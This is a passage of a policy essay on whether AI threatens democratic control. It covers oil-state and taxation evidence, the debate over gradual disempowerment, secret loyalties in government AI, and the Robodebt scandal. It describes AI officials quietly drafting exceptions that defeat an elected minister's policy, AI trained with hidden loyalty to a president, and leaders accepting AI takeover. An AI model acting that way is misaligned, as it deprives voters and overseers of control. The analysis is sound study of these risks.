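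### What governments can require of AI developers now

Someone must have the authority to impose these safeguards on the companies that build the models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its restriction or withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army of loyal robots.

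The American federal government relies more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditor could look for secret loyalties if the company gave it enough access, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

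Companies can also use their sales contracts to limit what governments do with AI. Forethought sees this as a useful protection because a government cannot change the terms by itself, but the government can punish a company that insists on them. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to let the US military use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in response, and the company went to court.

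The limits Anthropic defended are close to those Forethought recommends. But a private company chose them, and the government it refused was elected. If armies and ministries came to depend on a few AI suppliers, a company that could withhold its models to prevent a coup could also withhold them to get its way on taxes or regulation. Legislatures could avoid this by writing the limits into law, which would bind both the company and the president as long as the AI, or the people in charge of it, obeyed the law.

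## Do governments that depend less on their citizens serve them worse?

Legislators are likely to pass such limits only if they still have to answer to voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect voters to lose their power over legislators once the state no longer needs their work, taxes and military service, while Goldstein and Salib expect elections to preserve it. Governments have depended on their citizens to very different degrees, and researchers have measured what happened when states found oil, sent out tax collectors, raised mass armies and built schools.

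### Oil money and democracy

A rentier state lives mainly on income from abroad that few of its citizens help to produce. The economist Hazem Beblawi set out the usual conditions in 1987: the income comes from abroad, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to generate it while everyone else spends it or hands it out. Oil exporters often meet these conditions, but coffee exporters rarely do, because coffee needs many pickers and the money goes first to growers and traders.

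In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether countries that rely on oil and mineral exports are less democratic. He used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10. He compared these scores with the value of fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of the economy, and controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's previous score. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait, Angola or Nigeria did in 1995 lowers a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs far more people for the same export earnings, so this difference is consistent with the idea that people gain from being needed.

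Ross found at least tentative support for each explanation he considered. A government with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on police and soldiers, and its economy can grow without the education and skilled jobs that often help people organise. The same could happen under a government that lived on AI profits.

The estimated harm is much smaller in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. If income per head was $800 before the discovery, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points after five years. At $8,000, it predicts a loss of 0.16. Large discoveries also had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. This is reassuring for rich democracies, though AI could come to dominate their economies as oil never did.

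All these estimates come largely from comparing countries such as Kuwait and Denmark, which differ in far more than oil. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each country only with its own past. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. But his data covered only 27 years, and few countries go from having no oil to depending on it in that time.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow countries before and after they came to rely on oil or minerals. It found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country more authoritarian. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) also followed countries over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy.

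Andersen and Ross replied that the long data series obscures a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Oil made authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic only after governments took over the industry. If this is right, the danger comes from money that goes straight to rulers, and a government-owned AGI would threaten democracy more than an equally profitable, privately owned one.

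The most recent attempt to combine the evidence, Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), is more than a decade old. It pooled 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss. The strength of the link varied between regions and depended on a country's political and economic institutions. Later work on oil discoveries by Masi and Ricciuti also finds effects that differ between countries. But pooling cannot correct a fault that many of the studies share. They drop countries with missing figures, which leaves too many democracies in the sample because authoritarian governments publish fewer statistics.

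Oil probably helps some rulers who face no real elections keep avoiding them. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 19% of the economy in Venezuela and 13% in Norway. Both countries held competitive elections then, but only Norway still does. Venezuela had also been through years of debt, falling incomes and corruption scandals, so oil was at most one cause of the loss of competitive elections there.

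### Norway and Kuwait

Norway struck oil in 1969, 155 years after it established a parliament and 56 years after it adopted universal suffrage. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the money. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, saves most of what it receives in a fund that invests abroad, and tries to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Norwegians pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, so their government still depends on their work.

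Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. In 1938, merchants who helped finance Kuwait's government pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, but he dissolved it within months. Once oil exports began after the Second World War, he and his successors no longer needed the merchants' money. Kuwait did gain an elected assembly in 1963, and its members often questioned ministers and blocked laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

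Kuwaiti citizens have nonetheless received a great deal from their government. They pay no income tax, have free schools and health care, and mostly work for the state. Ross's scores measure democracy, not whether a government provides its people with food, housing and health care. For Kuwaitis, oil has coincided with weak control over the government but generous protection from it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

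Kuwait is also a problem for the theory that states look after the people they need. About two-thirds of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies. The economy could hardly run without them, yet they have no vote and receive far less from the state than citizens, whose work the economy could more easily spare. Citizenship predicts what people receive from the state much better than their economic usefulness does. One reply is that an employer can replace any single foreign worker, while the ruling family needs the loyalty of citizens, who staff its ministries and army. AI officials and soldiers could remove that need, and we cannot tell from Kuwait whether the state would then remain generous to its citizens.

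### When AI companies pay the taxes

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison between a rentier state and a democracy that taxes AI. They point out that Beblawi did not consider even a large income from inside the country enough to make a state a rentier.

Beblawi's definition supports their argument more than his reasoning does. He excluded domestic rents because they only move income around within an economy where other people are producing things, and the government still needs those producers. If AI did the producing, every payment could stay inside the country and the government might still need hardly anyone.

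Who owns the income therefore matters more than whether it comes from home or abroad. Suppose a government gets 80% of its budget from one AI company, which has 2,000 employees and earns most of its money from customers abroad. As in Kuwait, foreigners supply the income and very few people help to generate it. The remaining difference is that a private company holds the money until the government taxes it, which gives the company's owners leverage over the government but gives ordinary citizens none.

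Goldstein and Salib's comparison of AI owners with striking workers therefore holds only if many people run their own AI systems. Owning shares would protect people less, because a shareholder receives dividends but can neither stop the company from paying its taxes nor switch off its machines. Citizens who had only shares, or no stake at all, would have to rely on elections.

Ireland gives some idea of how depending on a few companies affects a democracy. Corporation tax has recently supplied more than a quarter of the country's tax revenue, and ten companies, most of them American, pay more than half of that tax. Elections remain free and public spending has risen. But when the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government went to court alongside Apple to avoid receiving the money, because it wanted to protect a tax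 system that attracted investment and jobs. Voters did not punish it severely. The case supports Dorrell's warning that such a state may come to answer to corporate interests, although Irish voters had their own reasons to want the companies to stay, since many of them worked there.

### Does paying tax give people a voice?

The rentier argument assumes that people who pay tax demand more from their government. Historians have made the same claim about early modern Europe, where kings who needed money for wars had to grant their subjects a say. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested this assumption in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began to collect property tax from ordinary residents for the first time, and it chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit. The collectors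 went door to door, registered the owners and asked for payment on the spot.

The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. This 31% increase implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. Taking part cost people roughly a day's household income on average, so it required more commitment than answering a survey. The effect showed no sign of fading over an average of eight months.

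People on the register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who had not. Weigel thinks the best explanation is bargaining, in which people withhold payment until the government offers something in return. At the meetings, residents asked for better roads and a more open government in exchange for future tax. A government funded by AI companies would not have to ask its citizens for tax, so they would have no payments to withhold.

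But the study measured what citizens demanded, and a government can ignore demands. It also took place in a very weak state that most residents had never paid. K4D's *Taxation and Accountability*, a review of research on low- and middle-income countries, concludes that taxation and accountability are linked but that one does not automatically produce the other.

Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether taxation makes people demand more accountability than other sources of revenue do. In laboratory games in Uganda, the political scientist Lucy Martin found that taxation made people 12% more willing to punish leaders who misused money, and 30% more willing among those with the most experience of paying tax. She attributes this to loss aversion, since people mind losing money they have held more than missing out on a gain. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019), in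 *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, tested representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans. About half were willing to sign petitions and give money to have public spending scrutinised, and it made little difference whether the revenue came from taxes, oil or foreign aid.

The way a government collects tax may explain some of the disagreement. Many poor countries rely heavily on value-added tax, which shoppers pay without seeing it on a bill. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) find that hidden taxes like this give people little sense that the budget is theirs, and that across countries the link between taxation and accountability applies mainly to direct taxes. An experiment in *Accountability and taxation* separated the effect of earning the taxed money through work from the effect of holding it before the state takes it. People demanded more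 accountability when they had done both. Most voters would neither have earned nor held the money raised by a tax on AI companies.

But people can feel that public money is theirs without having earned it. *Owning It* describes experiments in Ghana and Uganda in which a stronger sense of ownership made people demand more of their government, whatever the source of the money. This would help explain why so many Ghanaians and Ugandans wanted to keep watch over oil revenue. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and when the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend part of the fund's earnings on public services, 83% said no. Defending their own payments is not quite the same as watching how the government spends the rest, but the vote suggests that citizens might stay more alert if a democracy paid them AI revenue as a dividend than if it spent the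 money on their behalf.

Even today, the prospect of collecting more tax may give governments little reason to provide services. It is a reason only if better services make people more willing to pay. *The Fiscal Contract up Close* examined a large experiment in Mexico City, where the government improved infrastructure in some neighbourhoods. Property values rose, but tax payments did not change, even when officials reminded residents what their taxes paid for. A city government that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to build the improvements, so it must have built them for some other reason.

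### Mass armies, the vote and taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed their people as soldiers. Von Knebel notes that universal suffrage often arrived around the time of major wars. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. But the need for soldiers and broad voting rights do not always seem to go together. New Zealand let all adult men and women vote in 1893 without a major war. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906.

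*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, found that mass mobilisation for war raised top inheritance tax rates substantially, while widening the vote had little effect. The study covered about 20 countries from 1816 to 2000. It compared how top rates changed in countries that raised mass armies or widened the vote with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. The top federal income tax rate in the United States also rose sharply during the First World War, from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

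Scheve and Stasavage think war made a new argument persuasive. If the state conscripted poor men's sons, it seemed fair to make the rich pay more, particularly when some of them were profiting from the war. This gives some reason to doubt that a majority without wages would vote for heavy taxes on the owners of AI, since poor majorities have had the vote in peacetime and left the largest fortunes lightly taxed. But most of those voters had wages to live on, and welfare states draw much of their money from taxes that nearly everybody pays. Voters who had lost their jobs would have a stronger reason to tax the rich than those voters did.

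The decline of mass armies provides a second test. During the Vietnam War, Americans who wanted to lower the voting age argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment gave the vote to 18-year-olds. The draft ended two years later, but young Americans kept the vote, which was now written into the constitution. The top income tax rate, which each new Congress could change, has fallen from 94% at the end of the Second World War to 37% today. But the country still needed young people as workers and taxpayers, so the end of the draft reduced the government's dependence on them in only one way.

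### Who wanted mass schooling

In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan followed 109 countries over 200 years and found that becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary school enrolment on average, even though schools look like a public good that voters would demand and autocrats would neglect. States typically began to run primary schools almost a century before democratization. In three-quarters of the countries, most children were already attending school by the time they became democratic.

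Democracy expanded schooling in countries where most people still lacked it, as selectorate theory predicts. Such countries were rare only because autocrats had usually built the schools already. Voters may be good at winning services they lack, but they played a smaller part in creating public schooling than the theory's supporters might expect.

Duvenaud's account of Prussia emphasises capable soldiers, while Paglayan puts more weight on obedience. In later work she finds that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, hoping to teach the children of rebellious populations to accept the state's authority. If so, rulers educated people partly because they feared revolt. Even if AI made workers unnecessary, rulers could still have that motive for as long as people were able to revolt. Schools might then stay open but teach loyalty instead of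 skills, a change that enrolment figures would not show.

### Retired people

Retired people do little paid work, and hardly any of them could serve as soldiers, but democracies spend heavily on them. According to the OECD, its members spent an average of about 8% of their national income on public pensions around 2020. People over 65 had nearly 90% of the average person's income. They pay some tax on their pensions and purchases, and many look after grandchildren, but few governments gain financially from keeping them alive. If governments neglected everyone whose work they didn't need, pensioners should be among the first to suffer.

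Elderly people's votes are an obvious reason for governments to pay pensions, but evidently not the only one. *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), by the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, compared pension systems across many countries and found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar wealth and populations of similar age. Votes may still protect pensions where people have them.

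Pensioners are protected partly because the state needs their working children, who would have to support them if pensions stopped and would lose the pensions they expect themselves. Many workers also regard a pension as wages they have earned but not yet received, and would have less reason to pay contributions if the government broke its promise. AGI could remove both protections at once. The state might no longer need a younger generation that would take the pensioners' side, and people who had never worked could not claim that they had earned the money.

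Paying everybody at the same rate would also cost more. People over 65 make up a little under a fifth of the population in OECD countries, so it would take over 40% of national income instead of 8%. An economy that AI had made much richer could afford this more easily. But the owners of AI would fund most of the payments, and they would have no wages to protect and would not expect to need the scheme in old age.

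### What would change each side's mind

All this evidence comes from states that still depended on some people. Kuwait brought in foreign workers, the United States ended the draft but still needed workers, and pensioners have working children. In each case, one form of dependence weakened while others remained. The historical record therefore fits two accounts. If any one form of dependence is enough to make a government behave well, several could end without much harm, and people could then suffer badly when the last one ended. If elections are the main reason governments behave well, every form of economic dependence could end and people could still be safe.

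The best future test of the neglect argument would be an established democracy where taxes on wages fell from half of government revenue to almost nothing while the country grew richer. The argument would gain support if the services and payments most voters wanted declined for a long time under successive elected governments that had plenty of money. A decline caused by lack of money would be weak evidence, because that can happen even where the state depends on its workers. Greece, for example, cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because its creditors insisted, while the state still depended heavily on its workers.

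Goldstein and Salib would have much stronger evidence if, over a series of elections in several such countries, voters removed governments that cut people's incomes and the next governments restored the money. One or two years of continued payments would not be enough, since a government may keep paying out of habit. The best evidence would come from a government that lost an election and left office even though it had machines that could have kept it in power.

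Researchers could narrow the disagreement before AGI arrives. They could test whether, in countries that were already democracies when oil revenue arrived after the 1970s, election results had less influence on public spending as the state's need for ordinary taxes fell. They could also run an experiment similar to the Kananga one, using a public dividend. Officials could tell some recipients that the money was a government grant and others that it was their share of something they owned, then compare how many from each group came to the next public meeting.

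## Would elected officials keep real authority over AI officials?

Elections protect people only if the winners can decide what the state does. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, the power to determine the result. A minister who signs whatever her department sends her has only formal authority. Ministers and the voters they represent might be left with only formal authority even if nobody plotted a coup and every AI official did as it was asked.

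*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) shows how a boss can lose real authority even if no one disobeys. A boss who doesn't know which option is best will usually approve the choice of a subordinate who does, as long as their interests overlap enough. Suppose a department brings its minister 200 decisions a year and she has time to study 40. She has real authority over a fifth. If AI officials prepare 2,000 decisions a year and she can still study only 40, her share falls to 2%, although her legal powers are the same. The 2% understates her influence if she picks the most important cases.

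How much she loses depends on what the AI officials choose in the other 1,960 cases. If they always choose what she would have chosen, the decisions are the same and she just has less work. If they differ from her in 5% of these cases, 98 decisions a year go against her wishes and she never finds out.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicts that politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for AI systems. He thinks this may look like an improvement at first, because good politicians already rely heavily on advisers, and those with better advice should represent their voters better.

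### Would those in office see it coming?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doubts that leaders would lose power this way. Davidson (2025) responds to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that their story is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with everyone else's power. He accepts that such a group could emerge without anyone seizing power, because states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no value. But he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the state and the top AI companies would then lose power themselves. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that if AI were well aligned, this would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

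He argues that only a few people would have to act, because a handful of countries and companies lead in AI and he thinks dozens of people control them. If those people had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers where their policies were leading. A president who learned that a reform would make the presidency ceremonial could drop the reform or correct the AI. Rivalry between countries might tempt leaders to hand over more authority than they wanted to, but they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The loss of authority would also be gradual, so people could study it as it happened and use AI to respond.

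This only partly reassures voters, because it explains how a president would keep power, and the president may be the person voters need to restrain. For everyone else, Davidson suggests an AI that actively represents each person's political interests. Duvenaud says in his interview that he doubts governments would let citizens have such loyal advisers.

Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, replied in the comments on Davidson's post. He agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad ones. A leader who likes flatterers could choose a flattering AI. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might fail to give enough warning of relative disempowerment, even if they warned people of a threat to their lives. This matters because a country with hollow elections and rising incomes would fit the description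 of relative disempowerment.

In his notes, Davidson also tries to show how leaders could miss the danger despite well-aligned AI. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop selling models whose honest answers are unwelcome. Governments want AI that justifies their competition with other countries. Eventually even company executives have no truthful system to consult. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be accurate wherever users can check it, and that honesty might carry over to subjects they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use.

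David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, argued in the same discussion that leaders could understand the danger and go ahead anyway. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Anyone who took such a deal would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would push others to take it too. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also disagree about how to divide the benefits. If two governments could share benefits worth 100 by keeping people in charge of their armies, but each insisted on 60, they would get nothing.

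Davidson replied that this story seemed to involve misalignment, because a leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger denied that it did, but said he worried mainly that well-aligned AI may be slower or less capable, in which case competition may lead people to use less aligned AI even when they know how to build the well-aligned kind. Davidson suggests in his notes that imperfect alignment might not last, since millions of AI researchers could work on the problem at more than 100 times human speed. But he allows that it might persist, and that making AI safe might always involve some disadvantage. Neither has evidence about how large that disadvantage would be or how long it would last, and a country might give up a good deal of control in the meantime.

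### Loyal to the state or to the person in office

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly over the word "aligned". Kulveit thinks people could lose control even if AI did what its developer wanted and handled conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He would accept that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment, but only if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power if AI met even the weaker standard.

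Kulveit then asked whom the American government's AIs would be aligned to. If they were aligned to the government as a body, no human would have real power over it, and office holders would rubber-stamp its decisions. If they were aligned to a particular person, such as the president, the country would be moving from a republic to a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the American state and its citizens would fight such a change.

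The imagined disability agency can show what alignment to an institution might mean. Suppose its AI officials have standing instructions to keep overpayments below 1% of spending, and a newly elected minister has promised to stop reassessing people with lifelong conditions every year. The AI officials calculate that this change would raise overpayments to 3%, and they draft regulations with so many exceptions that most of the reassessments continue. By faithfully following the agency's instructions, they have kept voters from getting the policy they voted for.

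Human organisations already behave like this to some extent. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. But human officials can change their minds, resign or tell a minister privately why her plan keeps failing. AI officials could explain themselves too, perhaps better than people do, if they were told to prioritise the minister's understanding.

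Davidson asked why ministers in this position wouldn't see what was happening and adjust the AI's goals. The answer depends on who is allowed to adjust them. If the minister can rewrite every instruction on her own, the AI officials serve her, and she can also tell them to stop paying her opponents. If she needs the consent of parliament or a court, she may be stuck with instructions she dislikes, but the same requirement makes it harder for a minister to change them for abusive ends.

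He also asked why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. It might, but citizens would then be protected without having control, and their safety would depend on how the AI interpreted those purposes.

AI officials loyal to one person would spare a dictator the work of keeping a human bureaucracy obedient. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay about the American military's use of AI, notes that about 1% of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff, and that the Soviet KGB went through several purges to ensure loyalty. A president who controlled the training or instructions of an AI bureaucracy could use a software update instead of a purge to keep it loyal.

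### Would loyalty to the law solve the problem?

Ordinary civil servants serve both the institution and the minister. They follow the minister on policy but also answer to statutes, courts and auditors. AI officials could have similarly divided loyalties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which would be loyal to the people it worked for only within the bounds of the law.

That would rule out an order to punish a district for its votes, but it would leave most government decisions open, because the law usually allows a wide choice. Suppose parliament gives the disability agency an extra 100 million to improve claimants' lives. The agency could lawfully raise payments, hire doctors or adapt homes, and somebody has to choose. If the minister's instructions decide the matter, voters can reward or punish her for the result. If the AI officials decide by the agency's own standards,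 the minister is again only signing what they send her.

Making AI officials loyal to the law therefore avoids Kulveit's dilemma only if they also follow elected politicians wherever the law leaves a choice. The two rules are compatible, and democracies already ask much the same of human civil servants. But they do not settle who builds the loyalty into the AI or who checks that it is there.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that in the United States, the only agencies in a position to monitor AI models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which the president leads. That branch also has a motive to make the models loyal to itself, and its enormous leverage over the companies that build them gives it the means. The foundation warns that a company hoping for faster approval or a better chance at a contract might bias its models towards what it thinks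 the executive wants, even without being asked.

Such a bias could also weaken the other branches. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI models already shape what policymakers in every branch read, draft and decide. In August 2025, the federal purchasing agency signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. If a legislator used a biased model to investigate a president, the investigation could go wrong even if no official refused to cooperate.

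The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The team would try to make the models put an executive official above the law or the Constitution, and would report its findings to Congress and, where possible, to the public. This would give elected legislators a way to check AI officials without the president's cooperation. The team, like any outside auditor, would still have difficulty finding a well-hidden loyalty.

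Control over the models' values is already disputed. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe an expansive federal effort to dictate those values through executive orders, purchasing rules and two enforcement agencies' actions. They argue that regulating the documents in which companies set out their models' values raises free speech problems under the First Amendment. If courts agreed, a president would have less power over the AI that millions of people use, but unelected companies would keep writing the values of models that public offices also buy.

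### The British crown

Kulveit doubts that formal power would keep bringing real power, and his main example is the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what those customs were and could spend the money. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what they collect or how it is spent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says the change happened very gradually, as important decisions moved to Parliament and the free press. A president could likewise find that AI officials ran the country in the president's name.

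One reader of Davidson's post objected that this history involved a lot of violence. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed, and his successor accepted much tighter limits. Americans won their independence in a war that began partly over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers peacefully. On this reading, the equivalent would be AIs violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering peacefully, which is much closer to the usual story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

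The objection is convincing for the seventeenth century, when Parliament became stronger than the crown by force, but less so for later periods, when the crown's remaining powers became ceremonial largely through disuse. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no monarch has done so since. Parliament never abolished the royal veto, but monarchs stopped using it, and one who tried to use it now would cause a crisis. A president's power to overrule AI officials could lapse in the same way if every president found it wiser to accept their advice.

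Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't see their loss of authority coming. Charles I did see it coming and fought a civil war to prevent it, but he lost because Parliament could raise more money and a better army. A president who noticed AI officials taking over the real decisions would similarly need people or another system able to stop them.

The same reader suggested that persuasion also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some kings and aristocrats were sincerely persuaded by their arguments for giving people more power. AI that produced most of a country's books and films could similarly persuade people to give power to AI. But the reader thought that aristocrats put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because hardly anyone who flattered them was as witty. AI would make good writing plentiful, so even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1% of it, that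 share might be as engaging as the rest, and audiences might prefer it.

The analogy also fails because most of the power that British kings lost eventually passed to politicians whom the public could elect and dismiss. Power that elected politicians lost to AI officials would instead move away from anyone the public could dismiss.

### How much control do voters have now?

All these arguments assume that people now have control they could lose. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), David Manheim objected that people who warn of disempowerment rarely define that control. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, they couldn't reliably make it happen, because the company has legal protections and the government has to follow procedures. Manheim thinks even a very large majority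 might fail, and would certainly not succeed quickly. Companies already ignore laws, and a few people already hold much of the power, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Another commenter replied that a large enough majority could get its way through Congress if it cared strongly about the issue. Manheim answered that this works only if powerful people belong to the majority. Krueger, who joined the discussion, expects AI to continue an older trend in which technologies for processing information and predicting behaviour help turn money into influence. He contrasts his view with Duvenaud's, which puts more weight on a break with the past once people become redundant.

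Research on American policy supports part of Manheim's objection. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. Changes favoured by a narrow majority of the public happened about 30% of the time, and those favoured by 80% happened only about 43% of the time. Some of this resistance is deliberate, since the American constitution makes any change difficult, and some of it protects minorities. But a government of AI officials that blocked half the changes that majorities favoured would be no worse on this measure than the American government was in those years.

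Compared with democracies as they are, AI officials could increase voters' control. If they carried out popular policies that human departments had delayed for years, the 43% might rise to 60%. That rise would not prove that voters were in charge, because the AI officials might have chosen the same policies anyway. A better test would be whether voters who turned against a policy could end it by electing a party that promised to do so, even if the AI officials disagreed.

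Duvenaud accepts much of the objection. He told 80,000 Hours that people's control over their states is already very weak, most obviously in North Korea, where people would have changed the government long ago if they could. He draws a more worrying conclusion from this than Manheim does, since he thinks governments have treated people well mainly because they needed them. If he is right, voters have less control to lose than they believe, and that control would protect them less if governments stopped needing them.

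### If AI officials governed better

Losing control might be worth it if AI officials governed much better. Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He describes human beings as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. In a world with far more capable AI, letting people make the big decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old make them now. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people and match what people would have wanted. AI that reliably made such decisions could even increase people's effective control over their situation, and refusing to let it decide might be a grave mistake.

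His case is strong for much of what the disability agency does. Suppose human caseworkers get 10% of claims wrong and AI officials get 1% wrong. With 100,000 claims a year, keeping the caseworkers means 9,000 more mistakes each year. A claimant who went without money because of one of those mistakes could reasonably ask what she had gained from having a person decide.

But some decisions have no error rate because they depend on what a society values, such as whether the allowance should cover people with mild disabilities or whether the money should go to schools instead. Lazar and Pascal ask whether people want to give up the power and responsibility for choosing their society's values and priorities merely because AI performs so well. In a democracy, they write, the people are sovereign and should stand as equals and govern together. On this view, a government that decides for its citizens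 takes away their power to choose even if it makes the choice they would have made, just as a guardian would take that power from a competent adult even by always choosing well.

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that a right to take back control is not enough if experience suggests people will fail to use it. They also would not accept having some AGIs control others. They want the public to decide first whether to build AGI at all, and they cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop the development of a technology. They acknowledge that some people might welcome efficient and impartial rule by AGI, but they want that choice debated openly rather than made by default.

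Duvenaud's view falls between these two positions. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably looks "mostly handed off", provided that people would approve, on reflection, if the AI asked them how it was doing. But he wants people to keep control while they work out what they want, because he sees no reason to rely on luck, even though they might lose control and still get the future they would have chosen.

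Control is also valuable to someone who cares only about good government, because nobody can be sure beforehand how AI officials will turn out. Suppose human government is worth 100 a year to a country, good AI government would be worth 120, and bad AI government would be worth 40. If the chance of bad AI government is 30%, a permanent handover is worth 96 a year on average, so the country should refuse it. If voters could recognise a bad AI government after five years and return to human government, the handover would be worth about 112 a year on average over 50 years, so the country should accept it.

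If the chance of bad AI government fell to 5%, even a permanent handover would be worth 116 a year, and Davidson's case would be hard to reject on welfare grounds alone. Lazar and Pascal would object even if the chance were zero. The country would then have to decide whether governing itself was worth giving up 20 a year.

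## What automated government decisions have shown so far

A country that could recognise bad AI government within five years would have much less to fear from trying it. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have already automated some decisions badly, and courts and official inquiries have since worked out how long it took to stop each system. The systems were crude by today's standards, and Australia's, Robodebt, used arithmetic that could be done in a spreadsheet.

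### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefits and similar payments report their income every fortnight, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, began checking these reports automatically. The system took a person's income over a longer period from the tax office, divided it evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the department recorded a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

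Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so Robodebt would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000. To prove otherwise, she would need payslips, perhaps from years earlier. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its height Robodebt sent about that many letters in a week.

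In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. He also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

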